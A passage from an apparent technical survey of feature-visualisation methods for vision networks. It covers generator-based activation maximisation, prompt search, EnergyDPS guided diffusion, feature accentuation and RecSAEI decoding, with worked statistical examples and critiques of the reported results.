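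The images are also limited to what the optimiser can change, and Bladon and Bent's optimiser could only produce stills. For a region that responds to motion, it produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, so the encoder's prediction for this region evidently responds to signs of motion in still pictures. The images can't show whether real movement would have a stronger effect. They also can't show how a brain would respond, since nobody viewed them in a scanner.

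For work on photographs, it helps to save images throughout the optimisation and look at the one whose score matches those of the top photographs. If a feature such as fur or a face is already visible in that image, it is a plausible explanation for the photographs' scores. If the feature appears only at four times that score, the optimised image mainly shows how the network behaves on inputs it never receives in normal use.

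## Sampling images from a generative model

The penalties and fixed frequencies that keep optimised images close to photographs capture only simple properties of photographs. A generative model learns many more properties from examples, and a researcher can restrict the search to images that the model is likely to produce. The results look much more natural, but it is harder to tell whether a detail appears because it raises the score or because the generative model usually produces it.

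### Searching the inputs of an image generator

An image generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image G(y). Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced a method called DGN-AM, which changes the code instead of the pixels. It maximises

s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes from the score back to the image, and then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed.

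Nguyen and colleagues' generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from activation vectors in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and activations, and to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, would classify as real. The generator therefore works well when its input code is the activation vector of a photograph, but not with most other vectors. To stay near codes that work well, they set λ to 0.005 and kept each entry of the code between zero and an upper limit based on its values for real photographs.

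Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer, where every entry depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each entry of a convolutional code controls only a small patch, so nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. The images were best when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet.

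The researchers trained three new networks to find out whether the images looked realistic because of the neurons or because of the generator. Each network learned 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network they shuffled the quarters of each altered photograph, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the image. The same generator produced images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details for the altered classes, so it did not force everything to look normal.

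This is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. Each test network had to distinguish ordinary images from altered ones, so training pushed its outputs to depend on layout, colour or sharpness. Training pushes an ordinary classifier less towards depending on these properties, and the generator could supply them even if the classifier did not respond to them.

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more reassuring, because it showed that the generator didn't complete a bus every time part of one appeared. The images for "school bus" often didn't show the whole bus in a standard view, and only 2% of the training photographs did. When the researchers gave those photographs a class of their own and retrained the network, the images for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows, so the generator could draw a whole bus.

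### Searching for a text prompt

Diffusion models later replaced these generators in much of the research. A diffusion model is trained on photographs with varying amounts of random noise added, and learns to estimate the clean photograph. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean image and moves part of the way towards that estimate. Early estimates are blurry because many different photographs are consistent with the noisy image. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also takes a written prompt, which influences every estimate.

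One way to use such a model is to search for the prompt whose images score highest on average. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, credit *DiffExplainer* (2024) with introducing this approach. *DiffExplainer* optimises a soft prompt, a short list of vectors used in place of words. The vectors can take any value, which makes them easy to optimise, but they need not match real words, so a person can't read them.

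DEXTER produces a readable prompt:

1. A sentence with blanks goes into BERT, preceded by several adjustable vectors.
2. BERT fills each blank with a word.
3. Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into an image.
4. The classifier under study computes the activation that the method is meant to raise.
5. The gradient passes back through all three networks and changes only the adjustable vectors.

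A choice between words has no gradient, so DEXTER uses an approximation that selects one word but passes back the gradient of a smooth choice. The signal that reached the vectors was still too weak, so Carnemolla and colleagues keep a record of how well each word has done in each blank, and also train the vectors to make BERT predict the word that has done best on average.

They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images for each and counting how many activated the class. The average was about 75 for DEXTER, 65 for the class name alone, 60 for descriptions by ChatGPT and 40 for captions from DiffExplainer. For classes whose annotated features belong to the object itself, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER, at 86 compared with 88. DEXTER's advantage came from classes with incidental features, such as typical surroundings, where it averaged 63 and the class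 name averaged 43. DEXTER's search also needed several blanks, since with one word its average was 44, well below the class name's.

Such prompts can reveal what a classifier relies on. Carnemolla and colleagues generated images for the five neurons most active for "dog sled" in the layer before the output of a ResNet50 variant. None of the five features included a sled.

For many directions in hidden layers, however, there may be no good prompt. For example, if a direction responds to curves of one orientation, the prompt "curve" could bring in roads and rivers, and text-to-image models often mishandle instructions like "curve bending to the upper left". Soft prompts are less constrained than words, but they still steer the image through an input that the model learned to use for text.

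### Guiding each denoising step

A method called EnergyDPS needs no prompt because it applies the score's gradient while the diffusion model removes noise. It appears in Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. One sample takes N steps, counted down from N to 1:

1. Start with an image of pure noise, x_N.
2. At step i, let the diffusion model estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the noisy image xᵢ.
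3. Mix xᵢ with x̂₀ and add a little fresh noise to get x′ᵢ₋₁, the image that the model would produce without guidance.
4. Compute the score of the estimate, s(x̂₀), and its gradient with respect to xᵢ. This means working backwards through both the network under study and the diffusion model.
5. Add a multiple of this gradient:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢ β ∇ s(x̂₀)

6. Return to step 2 with the new image, until no steps remain.

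Here β sets the overall strength of the guidance and ζᵢ is the step size. The method scores the estimate rather than the noisy image because the network under study learned from clean photographs, and its response to a very noisy image may not be informative.

Scoring the estimated clean image is an older idea. *FreeDoM* (2023) steers a diffusion model by comparing features of the estimate with features of a condition, such as a reference picture. For models that work on latents, it first decodes the latents into images. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) uses guidance to reproduce an entire activation vector of CLIP or ResNet-50, by reducing the distance between the estimate's vector and a chosen one. This addresses a different question, because a complete activation vector specifies much more than the image's position along one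 direction.

### The distribution behind the method

EnergyDPS aims for images with a high average score that are otherwise as close as possible to natural images. To make "close" precise, let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and q(x) the distribution of the images shown to a viewer. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over images drawn from q, of how much more likely q makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale:

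KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x) / p(x))]

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is large if q often produces images that are very rare under p.

Among all distributions with an average score of at least m, the one closest to p turns out to be

q_β(x) = p(x) e^{βs(x)} / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is chosen so that the average score is exactly m. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 0.5, for example, an image that scores 10 gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over an image that scores 0.

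The proof is short. For any other distribution q that meets the requirement, inserting the formula for q_β into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β E_q[s(x)] + log Z

The left side can't be negative, and the average score E_q[s(x)] is at least m. It follows that

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z

The distribution q_β reaches this lower bound exactly, and no other distribution does. (If natural images already have an average score of m or more, β is zero and the answer is p itself.)

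### Why EnergyDPS only approximates it

To sample exactly from q_β, the correction at each step would have to depend on the average of e^{βs} over all the clean images that could lie under the noise. EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient of s(x̂₀), where x̂₀ is a single estimate that blends those images. If the clean image could have a golf ball on either the left or the right, the estimate may contain two faint smudges, and its score could be low even though both possible images would score highly.

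*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains another network to predict the correction. For ImageNet images, this took 300,000 training steps on eight GPUs at 128 by 128 pixels, and 500,000 steps at 256 by 256. A new score or value of β would require retraining, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues consider impractical for thousands of SAE features.

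The experiments also depart from the formula by switching off the guidance whenever the score exceeds a cap. This prevents extreme values, but above the cap a higher score no longer gives an image more weight. The formula describes what the method aims for, and the actual samples may differ from it by an unknown amount.

### Thresholds and exponential weights in a simple case

Retrieval usually keeps only the images that score above a threshold. A simple example shows how this differs from exponential weighting. Let an "image" x be 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let its score be s(x) = v · x for a direction v of length 1. The scores then have the same Gaussian distribution as the individual numbers.

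Keeping only scores above 4 retains about 1 image in 31,600, and their average score is 4.23. Each retained image becomes about 31,600 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from p is log 31,600, or 10.36. Under exponential weighting, the scores follow a Gaussian with mean β and standard deviation 1. Setting β to 4.23 gives the same average score with a KL divergence of β²/2, or 8.93.

Optimisation with a penalty on length, by contrast, finds the image that maximises s(x) − λ‖x‖², which is a multiple of v. When λ is chosen to give the same score, the image is 4.23v.

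| Method | Average score | KL from p | Usual length of an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 4 | 4.23 | 10.36 | about 100 |
| Exponential weights | 4.23 | 8.93 | about 100 |
| Optimum with a length penalty | 4.23 | infinite | 4.23 |

The natural length is about 100, the square root of the sum of 10,000 squared numbers that average 1. Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing an image at most half that long is below e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰. In this sense the penalised optimum is nothing like a natural image. The objection doesn't apply in the same form to MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in photographs, although they group MACO with the penalty methods.

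The example also shows that closeness to p does not guarantee clarity. The optimum, 4.23v, contains only the pattern v. In a typical exponentially weighted sample, that pattern accounts for only about 0.2% of the squared length and is hidden by unrelated variation, so a viewer would have to average many samples to see it. The problem is less severe with real photographs because they contain recognisable objects, but the viewer still has to work out what the samples have in common.

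### What a threshold does to the sample

Most images sampled with a threshold score only slightly above it. In the Gaussian example, 35% of the retained images score between 4 and 4.1, and only about 1% score above 5. With exponential weights, 22% score above 5 and 41% score below 4, so a viewer sees images from a wider range of scores.

This also makes thresholds sensitive to small changes. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 4.1 removes 35% of the retained images and raises the average score by about 0.1. Raising the average by the same amount by adjusting β changes the probability of any event by at most 4 percentage points. In a simulation with two-dimensional points, Zhou, Luo and colleagues also found that thresholds changed the distribution more than exponential weights did, though the differences were smaller. At the highest of three score levels, the largest difference from p in the probability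 of any event was 0.62 with a threshold and 0.51 with exponential weights.

The criticism applies most clearly to a random sample of everything above a cut-off. It applies less to a researcher who always shows the nine highest-scoring photographs, because showing ten instead adds only one picture. Exponential weights can't make up for a small collection. Of 50,000 photographs in the Gaussian example, only one or two would score above 4, so strong weighting would return the same few repeatedly. Sampling from a generative model has its clearest advantage here, because the model can produce an unlimited number of new images.

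The same mathematics shows that searching through prompts is less efficient if the prompts can't shift the distribution directly along v. Suppose they can shift it only along a direction w at 60 degrees to v. Raising the average score to 4.23 then takes a shift of 8.45 along w, because only half of that shift is along v. The KL divergence is 35.7, compared with 8.93 for a shift along v itself. The images also move 7.3 units at right angles to v, so they gain more of something irrelevant than of what v stands for.

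Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove that a restricted set of prompts can never do better than the exponentially weighted distribution for the same generator. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap in practice, which depends on whether any prompt in the set fits the direction.

### A comparison on DINOv3

Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a convolutional version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of the network's middle layers and randomly picked 100 of the autoencoder's features from those with high activations. The score was 0.3 times a feature's maximum activation over positions plus 0.7 times its average, with negative values counted as zero. They said this mixture was more stable than the maximum alone and reduced repeated textures.

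Each method was adjusted so that its images scored about as high as the top four ImageNet photographs. The average scores were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Four people and two AI models then saw four images at a time, without the name of the method. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

The paper's headline averages for the human ratings are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These match the first three people only. Including the fourth gives 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. The individual ratings are more informative:

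| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Every rater put EnergyDPS first, but the size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on the third rater, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible rating. Without that rater, the average lead shrinks from 0.86 to 0.30 points. The lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent.

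The raters didn't see the retrieved photographs, so the study doesn't show whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than the top images from ImageNet. A researcher would most want that comparison before giving up retrieval. The ratings also measure how clear the theme looked, not whether it was right, and nobody had to predict the feature's response to a new image.

DiffExplainer's low ratings are consistent with the argument about prompts, but prompts may not explain them fully, because the two methods also used different diffusion models. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, whose images were also used to train the SAE. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion is the stronger model, so the comparison should favour DiffExplainer. However, the model trained on ImageNet may be a better match for this purpose. DiffExplainer's images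 were less clear, but they reached high scores, so its prompts could activate the features.

DEXTER's readable prompts did much worse than the other methods in the one example that Zhou, Luo and colleagues show. For a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image scored 1.4, compared with about 15 for the others.

On one H100 graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, MACO 48 and DiffExplainer 217. The paper lists 4,252 seconds for retrieval, which is the time for a full pass through ImageNet. One pass can score every feature, so retrieval for 100 features takes about 43 seconds per feature.

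### Weaker responses need their own samples

The content of the samples can change with the strength of the guidance. For one DINOv3 feature, low-scoring samples showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court. Higher-scoring samples showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring samples would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and would miss its response to the court.

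Exponential weighting doesn't reliably sample every facet of a feature, even when β is low. The invented feature from the discussion of retrieval is active for 300 photographs of dogs, with scores around 3, and 200 of cars, with scores around 1.5, out of 50,000 photographs. With β = 2, about 94% of the weighted sample would be dogs, 5% would be photographs that don't activate the feature, and fewer than 1% would be cars. Lowering β raises the share of inactive photographs much faster than the share of cars, which never exceeds about 2% at any value of β.

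The cars would appear if the guidance aimed for a moderate score instead of a high one, because four in five photographs that activate this feature at close to 1.5 show cars. EnergyDPS works with any quantity that has a gradient, so it could aim for 1.5 with a small change, replacing the score with a penalty on the score's distance from 1.5.

### Plausible details that the network ignores

The image that Nguyen and colleagues made for "lawn mower" contained grass, and they take this as a sign that the neuron responds to grass. As with the road in the optimised "car" images, the inference is reasonable when the optimisation has few restrictions. It is much weaker with a learned generator, which was trained on many images of lawn mowers on grass and may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

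Even perfect sampling would add features that don't affect the score if they are correlated with features that do. Suppose one number measures how much of a dog's muzzle an image contains and another measures how much of the rest of the head it contains. Both follow a standard Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.9 in natural images, and the score is the muzzle number. Exponential weighting with β = 3 raises the average muzzle number to 3, as intended, but also raises the average head number to 2.7. Nearly every sample would have a head, although the head number doesn't enter the score. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because nearly all images in the weighted distribution have heads.

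Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a second source of guidance, which rewarded images for matching a long description of a great white shark. Across four samples, the match rose from about 4 to 41 on CLIP's scale and the images changed drastically, but the SAE feature's score stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into an explanation. The result also suggests that one sample's content is weak evidence of what the direction responds to, since images with very different content can get similar scores.

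Measures of image quality are unlikely to catch such problems, because they score how good an image looks, whatever the reason. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, image quality fell on both of their automatic measures. It was still higher than MACO's on both, even though a face model is an odd source of images for features such as candles and mesh textures.

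The opposite error is to leave out something the network uses. If a direction responds strongly to regular stripes or fine speckle that rarely occurs in photographs, a diffusion model will tend to replace the pattern with something more natural that also scores fairly well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss unnatural patterns of this kind. This matters little for explaining responses to ordinary photographs, but optimisation from noise is the better tool for finding out how the network could fail on unusual inputs.

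Guidance may also introduce patterns that the viewer can't see. EnergyDPS ends with a gradient step and no further denoising, so a faint texture could account for part of the final score. The blurring test suggested for the brain encoder's images is a rough check for this.

Some of the generator's contributions are easy to identify. Running EnergyDPS with the same random noise but with β set to zero shows what the diffusion model would have drawn anyway, and repeating the sampling with a model trained on different photographs shows which details depend on the training data. Neither check can show whether the direction responds to a muzzle or to a head if every generator has learned that the two go together. To find that out, the researcher has to change one of them in an image and leave the other alone.

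## Changing a real photograph along the direction

A researcher can start from a photograph that shows a dog's whole head and change it to raise its score along the direction. If the muzzle changes and the rest of the head stays the same, the direction more likely responds to the muzzle than to the whole head. The viewer can also compare the result with the original to see what changed, instead of searching a whole picture for a theme.

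Two methods change a real photograph along a direction. Accentuation changes the photograph's pixels to raise its score. Reconstructive intervention changes the activation vectors that the network computed from the photograph, then uses a trained decoder to turn the new vectors into a picture. Accentuation always works on an image that the network can score directly. Reconstructive intervention needs no search through possible images, but the picture depends on what the decoder has learned to produce.

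### Optimising the photograph itself

According to *Feature Accentuation*, earlier attempts to start activation maximisation from a photograph usually failed in one of two ways. Either unrelated shapes spread across the picture because the changes had no limit, or changes to pixel values were limited so strictly that the score rose but the picture looked the same, as in an adversarial example.

Accentuation limits the change in an early layer's activations instead. It maximises

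s(τ(x)) − λ ‖f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the original photograph, x is the altered one, f_ℓ gives the activation vector at an early layer ℓ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The random transformation τ is a crop with a little added noise. The same τ applies to both images, so the penalty compares matching parts. The optimiser encodes x as weighted waves, as in the Fourier recipe, and starts from the photograph's own coefficients.

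Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. Suppose one image is uniform grey at brightness 0.50, another is uniform grey at 0.52, and a third has stripes that alternate between the two. The pixel distance from the striped image to either grey image is only 71% of the distance between the grey images. Yet a viewer would pick out the striped image as the different one, and it is also the furthest from the others when distance is measured in early layers, which respond to edges. A penalty on pixel distance is therefore small for faint patterns, and the optimiser spreads them over the whole picture, including the background. A penalty on distance in an early layer is larger for these patterns, so the changes concentrate on the parts of the photograph that most affect the score.

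A penalty at a late layer can leave the picture distorted. Late layers discard much of the detail in an image, so the optimiser can alter that detail without increasing the penalty much. For InceptionV1 the researchers mostly used a fairly early layer. For four other networks they used the ReLU layer nearest to a quarter of the way through the network.

### Setting the penalty and the crops

The result drifts far from the photograph when λ is zero and shows no visible change when λ is very large. This is partly because the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, not its square. Suppose the best available change raises the score by 3 for each unit of early-layer distance. If λ is 5, the penalty for any small change exceeds the gain in score, so the photograph stays as it was. If λ is 1, the optimiser keeps changing the image until further changes raise the score by less than 1 per unit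 of distance.

The useful range of λ lies between these extremes and can be found without inspecting the images. The researchers measured how far the altered photograph ended up from the original at very small and very large values of λ, then looked for values that gave a distance in between. They tested this on 50 random photographs with InceptionV1 and VGG11. The range differed between the two networks but hardly at all between photographs, so one search per network and layer is often enough. A learning rate that works when starting from noise can move the image far from the photograph in the first few steps, and later steps may never bring it back.

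At each step the optimiser draws 16 random transformations and averages the objective over them. Small crops sharpen the details because the network receives each part enlarged. But small crops alone produce tiny unrelated objects all over the picture, since an object that fills a small crop raises the objective there even if it makes no sense in the whole photograph. Mixing crops of all sizes, from 5% to 99% of the image, reduced this. The standard run takes 100 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

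MACO also works from a photograph if its fixed magnitudes come from that photograph instead of an average over many. The results were noisier and had less contrast than with the Fourier encoding, perhaps because the fixed magnitudes and the penalty together leave too little freedom to change the image.

### A school bus in a photograph of an iguana

Accentuation changes a photograph to raise the score, whether or not the photograph contains anything the direction responds to. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes whose logits the photograph lowered most, including "school bus". Parts of the result looked like a bus. A viewer could easily but wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original photograph.

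A photograph that already shows the feature about as well as it can will hardly change, because small changes no longer raise the score. The amount of change therefore doesn't measure how much of the feature was there. When a photograph does change, the optimiser adds whatever raises the score fastest from that starting point. If a dog's fur already contributes all it can, only the ears may change, even though the fur accounts for most of the score.

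The remedy in *Feature Accentuation* is a mask that hides the changes except where the original photograph already drove the score. Any heatmap method can supply the values for the mask. For a channel in a convolutional network, the grid of activations is enough. What matters is how the values become opacity. Heatmaps usually stretch from the lowest to the highest value within one image, so the strongest spot looks important even if it contributes almost nothing. Accentuation takes the scale from a large set of photographs instead:

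opacity = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here u is the heatmap value at one spot, and P₁ and P₂ are the values at two user-chosen percentiles of the whole set. If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10, a spot with value 6 shows half of the change. If the iguana's highest value for "school bus" is 0.5, the mask hides the entire bus. A heatmap scaled within that photograph would have marked the spot with that highest value at full strength.

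The mask can show that a region mattered, but not which feature of it did. If a yellow flower beside the iguana slightly raised the "school bus" logit, the mask could open there and reveal a wheel painted by the procedure, even though the network had responded only to the colour. Running the procedure in reverse, to lower the score, would help because it can't remove a wheel that was never in the photograph. If the yellow fades, the colour contributed to the original score.

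Accentuation suits misclassified photographs, because the viewer wants to know about one particular image. The network labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In a photograph of archery, orange-tipped arrows became the handle of a chainsaw. The curtain and the arrows plausibly explain the errors, but the researchers arrived at these explanations by looking at the pictures. Blurring the curtain and checking whether the "truck" logit falls would test the first explanation directly.

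### Similarity to the activations of real photographs

A network may not process an altered photograph the way it processes a real one. *Feature Accentuation* therefore measured path similarity, the correlation between images' activations at earlier layers. The researchers took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and accentuated each towards its own class, at five values of λ. They then compared each altered photograph with photographs of the same class other than its original.

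At suitable values of λ, the altered photographs, which the paper calls "super-natural", correlated more strongly on average with the class's photographs than those photographs did with each other. Without the penalty, the similarity fell towards the low level of images optimised from noise, so both the penalty and the starting point matter. With a very strong penalty, similarity was very high in early layers but lower in late ones.

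The correlation may rise above the natural level because accentuating "dog" in a photograph of a dog makes the image more typical of its class. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and a part peculiar to that photograph, with equal variance. Two photographs of the class would then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image with only the common part would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

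The test was also easy, because every photograph already belonged to the class being accentuated, so an unaltered copy would have reached the natural level. The result shows that accentuation can make a photograph of a dog more dog-like without leaving the usual path, but not that it can do the same when turning an iguana into a bus or when applied to neurons in hidden layers, where viewers need more reassurance.

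### How well accentuations predict other responses

The researchers also ran a prediction test with people. They picked 50 neurons at random from a late-middle layer of InceptionV1. For each neuron, they chose a target, a photograph crop that activated the neuron strongly but whose activations in that layer differed as much as possible from those of the image that activated the neuron most. Participants then chose which of two new crops they thought would activate the neuron more. Both crops resembled the target about equally, but the neuron's activation for one of them was exactly zero.

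One group had the accentuated target as its explanation, another had the neuron's top image from the dataset, and a third had no explanation:

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Printed standard error | Neurons for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top dataset image | 97 | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The last column adds up to 53, presumably because of ties. The paper reports p = .021 for the advantage of accentuations, which looks impossible given these standard errors. Accentuations and dataset images differ by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points on each, which would give a p-value of about 0.7.

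Each error in the table equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the group's accuracy and n is its number of participants, given in the appendix. This is the uncertainty for a single question put to about 98 people. Each group answered 50 questions, so the uncertainty in its overall average is much smaller than the error in the table.

The p-value makes sense if the test compared participants' averages. If each person answers 50 independent questions at this level of accuracy, their averages will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. For two groups of 98, that gives a standard error of about 1 point for the difference and a p-value near .013. A slightly larger standard deviation, about 7.5 points, gives .021. Comparing the two kinds of explanation neuron by neuron doesn't fit the reported p-value, because the questions would all have to be almost equally hard.

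The paper doesn't say which two groups the test compared. A neuron-by-neuron comparison of accentuations with the no-explanation condition would also give p = .021 if accuracy varied by about 17 points from neuron to neuron, which is quite believable. The paper would then report no test of accentuations against dataset images. But the p-value appears just after the description of that comparison, so the test seems more likely to have used participants' averages. Even then, the result for these 50 neurons, with one question each, may not carry over to other neurons.

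The design also favoured accentuation. The target was deliberately unlike the top dataset image, and the dataset group saw only one such image, where retrieval would normally supply several. The experiment is a fair test of the claim that one top image may not explain an unusual photograph, but a weak test of whether accentuation beats a well-chosen set of photographs. Also, 58.4% is not far above guessing.

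### When two directions agree on photographs but not on accentuations

A stricter use of accentuation comes from neuroscience. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from cells in the face-responsive areas of two macaques. For each recording site, they used responses to 800 photographs to fit a direction in a network's activation space, so that an image's score along that direction predicted how strongly the site would fire. They fitted one direction in an ordinary ResNet-50 and another in a version trained to resist adversarial examples. For many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

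They then changed ten photographs along each direction in 11 graded steps, some meant to raise the firing and some to lower it, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys. In the first monkey, the average correlation between firing and the intended steps was 0.855 for images from the resistant network and 0.470 for images from the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. Each average covers only five recording sites. By eye, the resistant network's images emphasised the outlines of faces, and the ordinary network's images relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

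*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a conference abstract, offers an explanation. A direction fitted to photographs can contain large components along which photographs hardly vary. These components barely affect the predictions for photographs, so the fitting doesn't remove them, but an optimiser can push an image a long way along them. Similarly, the fine texture in the earlier score a + 3t had little effect on photographs but a large effect on the optimised image.

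Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are fitted to photographs in a similar way, so they probably carry the same risk. A CAV could rank photographs of stripes correctly and still produce accentuations that show something other than stripes. Repeating the accentuation with CAVs from several training runs would be an easy check, because a component that the photographs don't determine is likely to differ between runs.

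### Changing the activations and decoding them

Reconstructive SAE Intervention, or RecSAEI, is the method of *From Activation to Intervention*. It works on the patch vectors of a vision transformer. To change feature k of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it replaces the vector f_p at patch p with

f′_p = f_p + (γ − 1) z_{p,k} d_k

where z_{p,k} is the feature's activation at that patch, d_k is its decoder direction, and γ is the factor by which the researcher wants to scale it. With γ = 1 nothing changes, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and γ = 2 doubles it.

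For example, suppose a patch has the activation vector (4, 5), and a feature has activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature contributes (3, 4), which leaves (1, 1) for everything else. Setting γ to 0 gives (1, 1), and setting it to 2 gives (7, 9). The remaining (1, 1) is unchanged in both cases. If the method started from the SAE's reconstruction of the vector instead, it would also lose whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and the viewer would see that loss mixed in with the intended change.

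The method changes only the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, and never fewer than four patches. The edited vectors pass through the last layer of the network, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. A viewer then compares a picture made with the feature reduced to one made with it increased.

In one case the top photographs showed birds with pale tail feathers, many of them flying or with their tails spread, so the feature could have been responding to colour, pose or flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter. Retrieval could have separated these properties only if the collection had enough perched birds with white tails and flying birds with dark tails.

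Accentuation could be tried on the same feature, but it would show something slightly different. It looks for any pixel changes that raise the feature through the network's layers, including faint texture. RecSAEI instead sets the activations directly to new values, which may be values that no photograph would give, and shows what the decoder produces from them.

### What the decoder adds

The decoder comes from a representation autoencoder, a design described in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). The vision network stays fixed while the decoder learns to rebuild each photograph from its patch vectors. *RAE-AR* (2026) explains that the decoder is trained to match the photograph's pixels, to match it on a measure of perceived similarity, and to produce images that another network classifies as real.

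The last of these rewards encourages the decoder to draw believable detail whether or not the activations specify it. If white tails usually come with a certain wing pattern in the training photographs, a decoder given more "white tail" may also draw the wing pattern. The less detail the vectors contain, the more the decoder has to make up. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), the source of RecSAEI's decoders, found that combining a network's last several layers improves the balance between reconstruction and image generation. RecSAEI's decoder receives only the final patch vectors, so it may have to make up more of the fine detail.

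The decoder can also fail to show a real change. The original design adds noise to the vectors during training so that the decoder can handle imperfect input. This training might make the decoder insensitive to a small intervention.

An edited picture should be compared with the decoder's picture of the unedited vectors, not with the photograph. The decoder's usual errors appear in both decoded pictures, so the comparison controls for them, but not for errors that depend on the edit, such as the wing pattern. *From Activation to Intervention* makes this comparison in its figures.

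Another check is to feed the decoded picture back into the network and measure the feature again. For single patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of interventions, compared with about half expected by chance. The activation rose steadily over the whole range of strengths in 63.1% of cases, and the average rank correlation between strength and activation was 0.71. Many of the pictures would therefore be misleading, because they are labelled "more of the feature" but the feature's activation falls or stays the same when they are fed back into the network. Anyone using the method can run this check on each picture and discard those that fail.

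### Features of the whole image

The decoder has no input for the extra vector that summarises the whole image in many vision transformers. To visualise an SAE feature of that summary vector, RecSAEI has to work through the patches. It computes the gradient g_p of the summary feature with respect to each patch vector, then rates every patch feature k by

σ_k = Σ_p |z_{p,k} (g_p · d_k)|

The sum covers the patches with most of the gradient. A patch feature gets a high rating only if it is active in the photograph and a change along its direction would affect the summary feature. The method keeps the highest-rated patch features and moves each patch along a sum of their directions, weighted by g_p · d_k.

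The obvious alternative to RecSAEI is to move the patches along the raw gradient. The researchers compared the two methods on 128 summary features, with five bird photographs each, using an equal and fairly strong push. The raw gradient raised the summary feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after decoding and re-encoding the feature had fallen by 18.5. RecSAEI, using 256 patch features, raised it by 99.8 inside the network and 33.9 afterwards, a loss of two thirds. The raw gradient seems to have found changes that the last layer amplifies but no picture can reproduce, similar to the speckle in images optimised from noise.

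For summary features, 87.0% of interventions moved the activation the intended way, compared with 64.4% for patch features. The higher rate for summary features isn't too surprising, because the method computes the push for each one from that feature's own gradient on the same photograph. The list of contributing patch features is harder to interpret. The same patch feature was the top contributor to all three summary features that the researchers broke down in detail. It was most active in the background, and changing it on its own altered nearly the whole picture.

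### Low-scoring images help more than reconstructions

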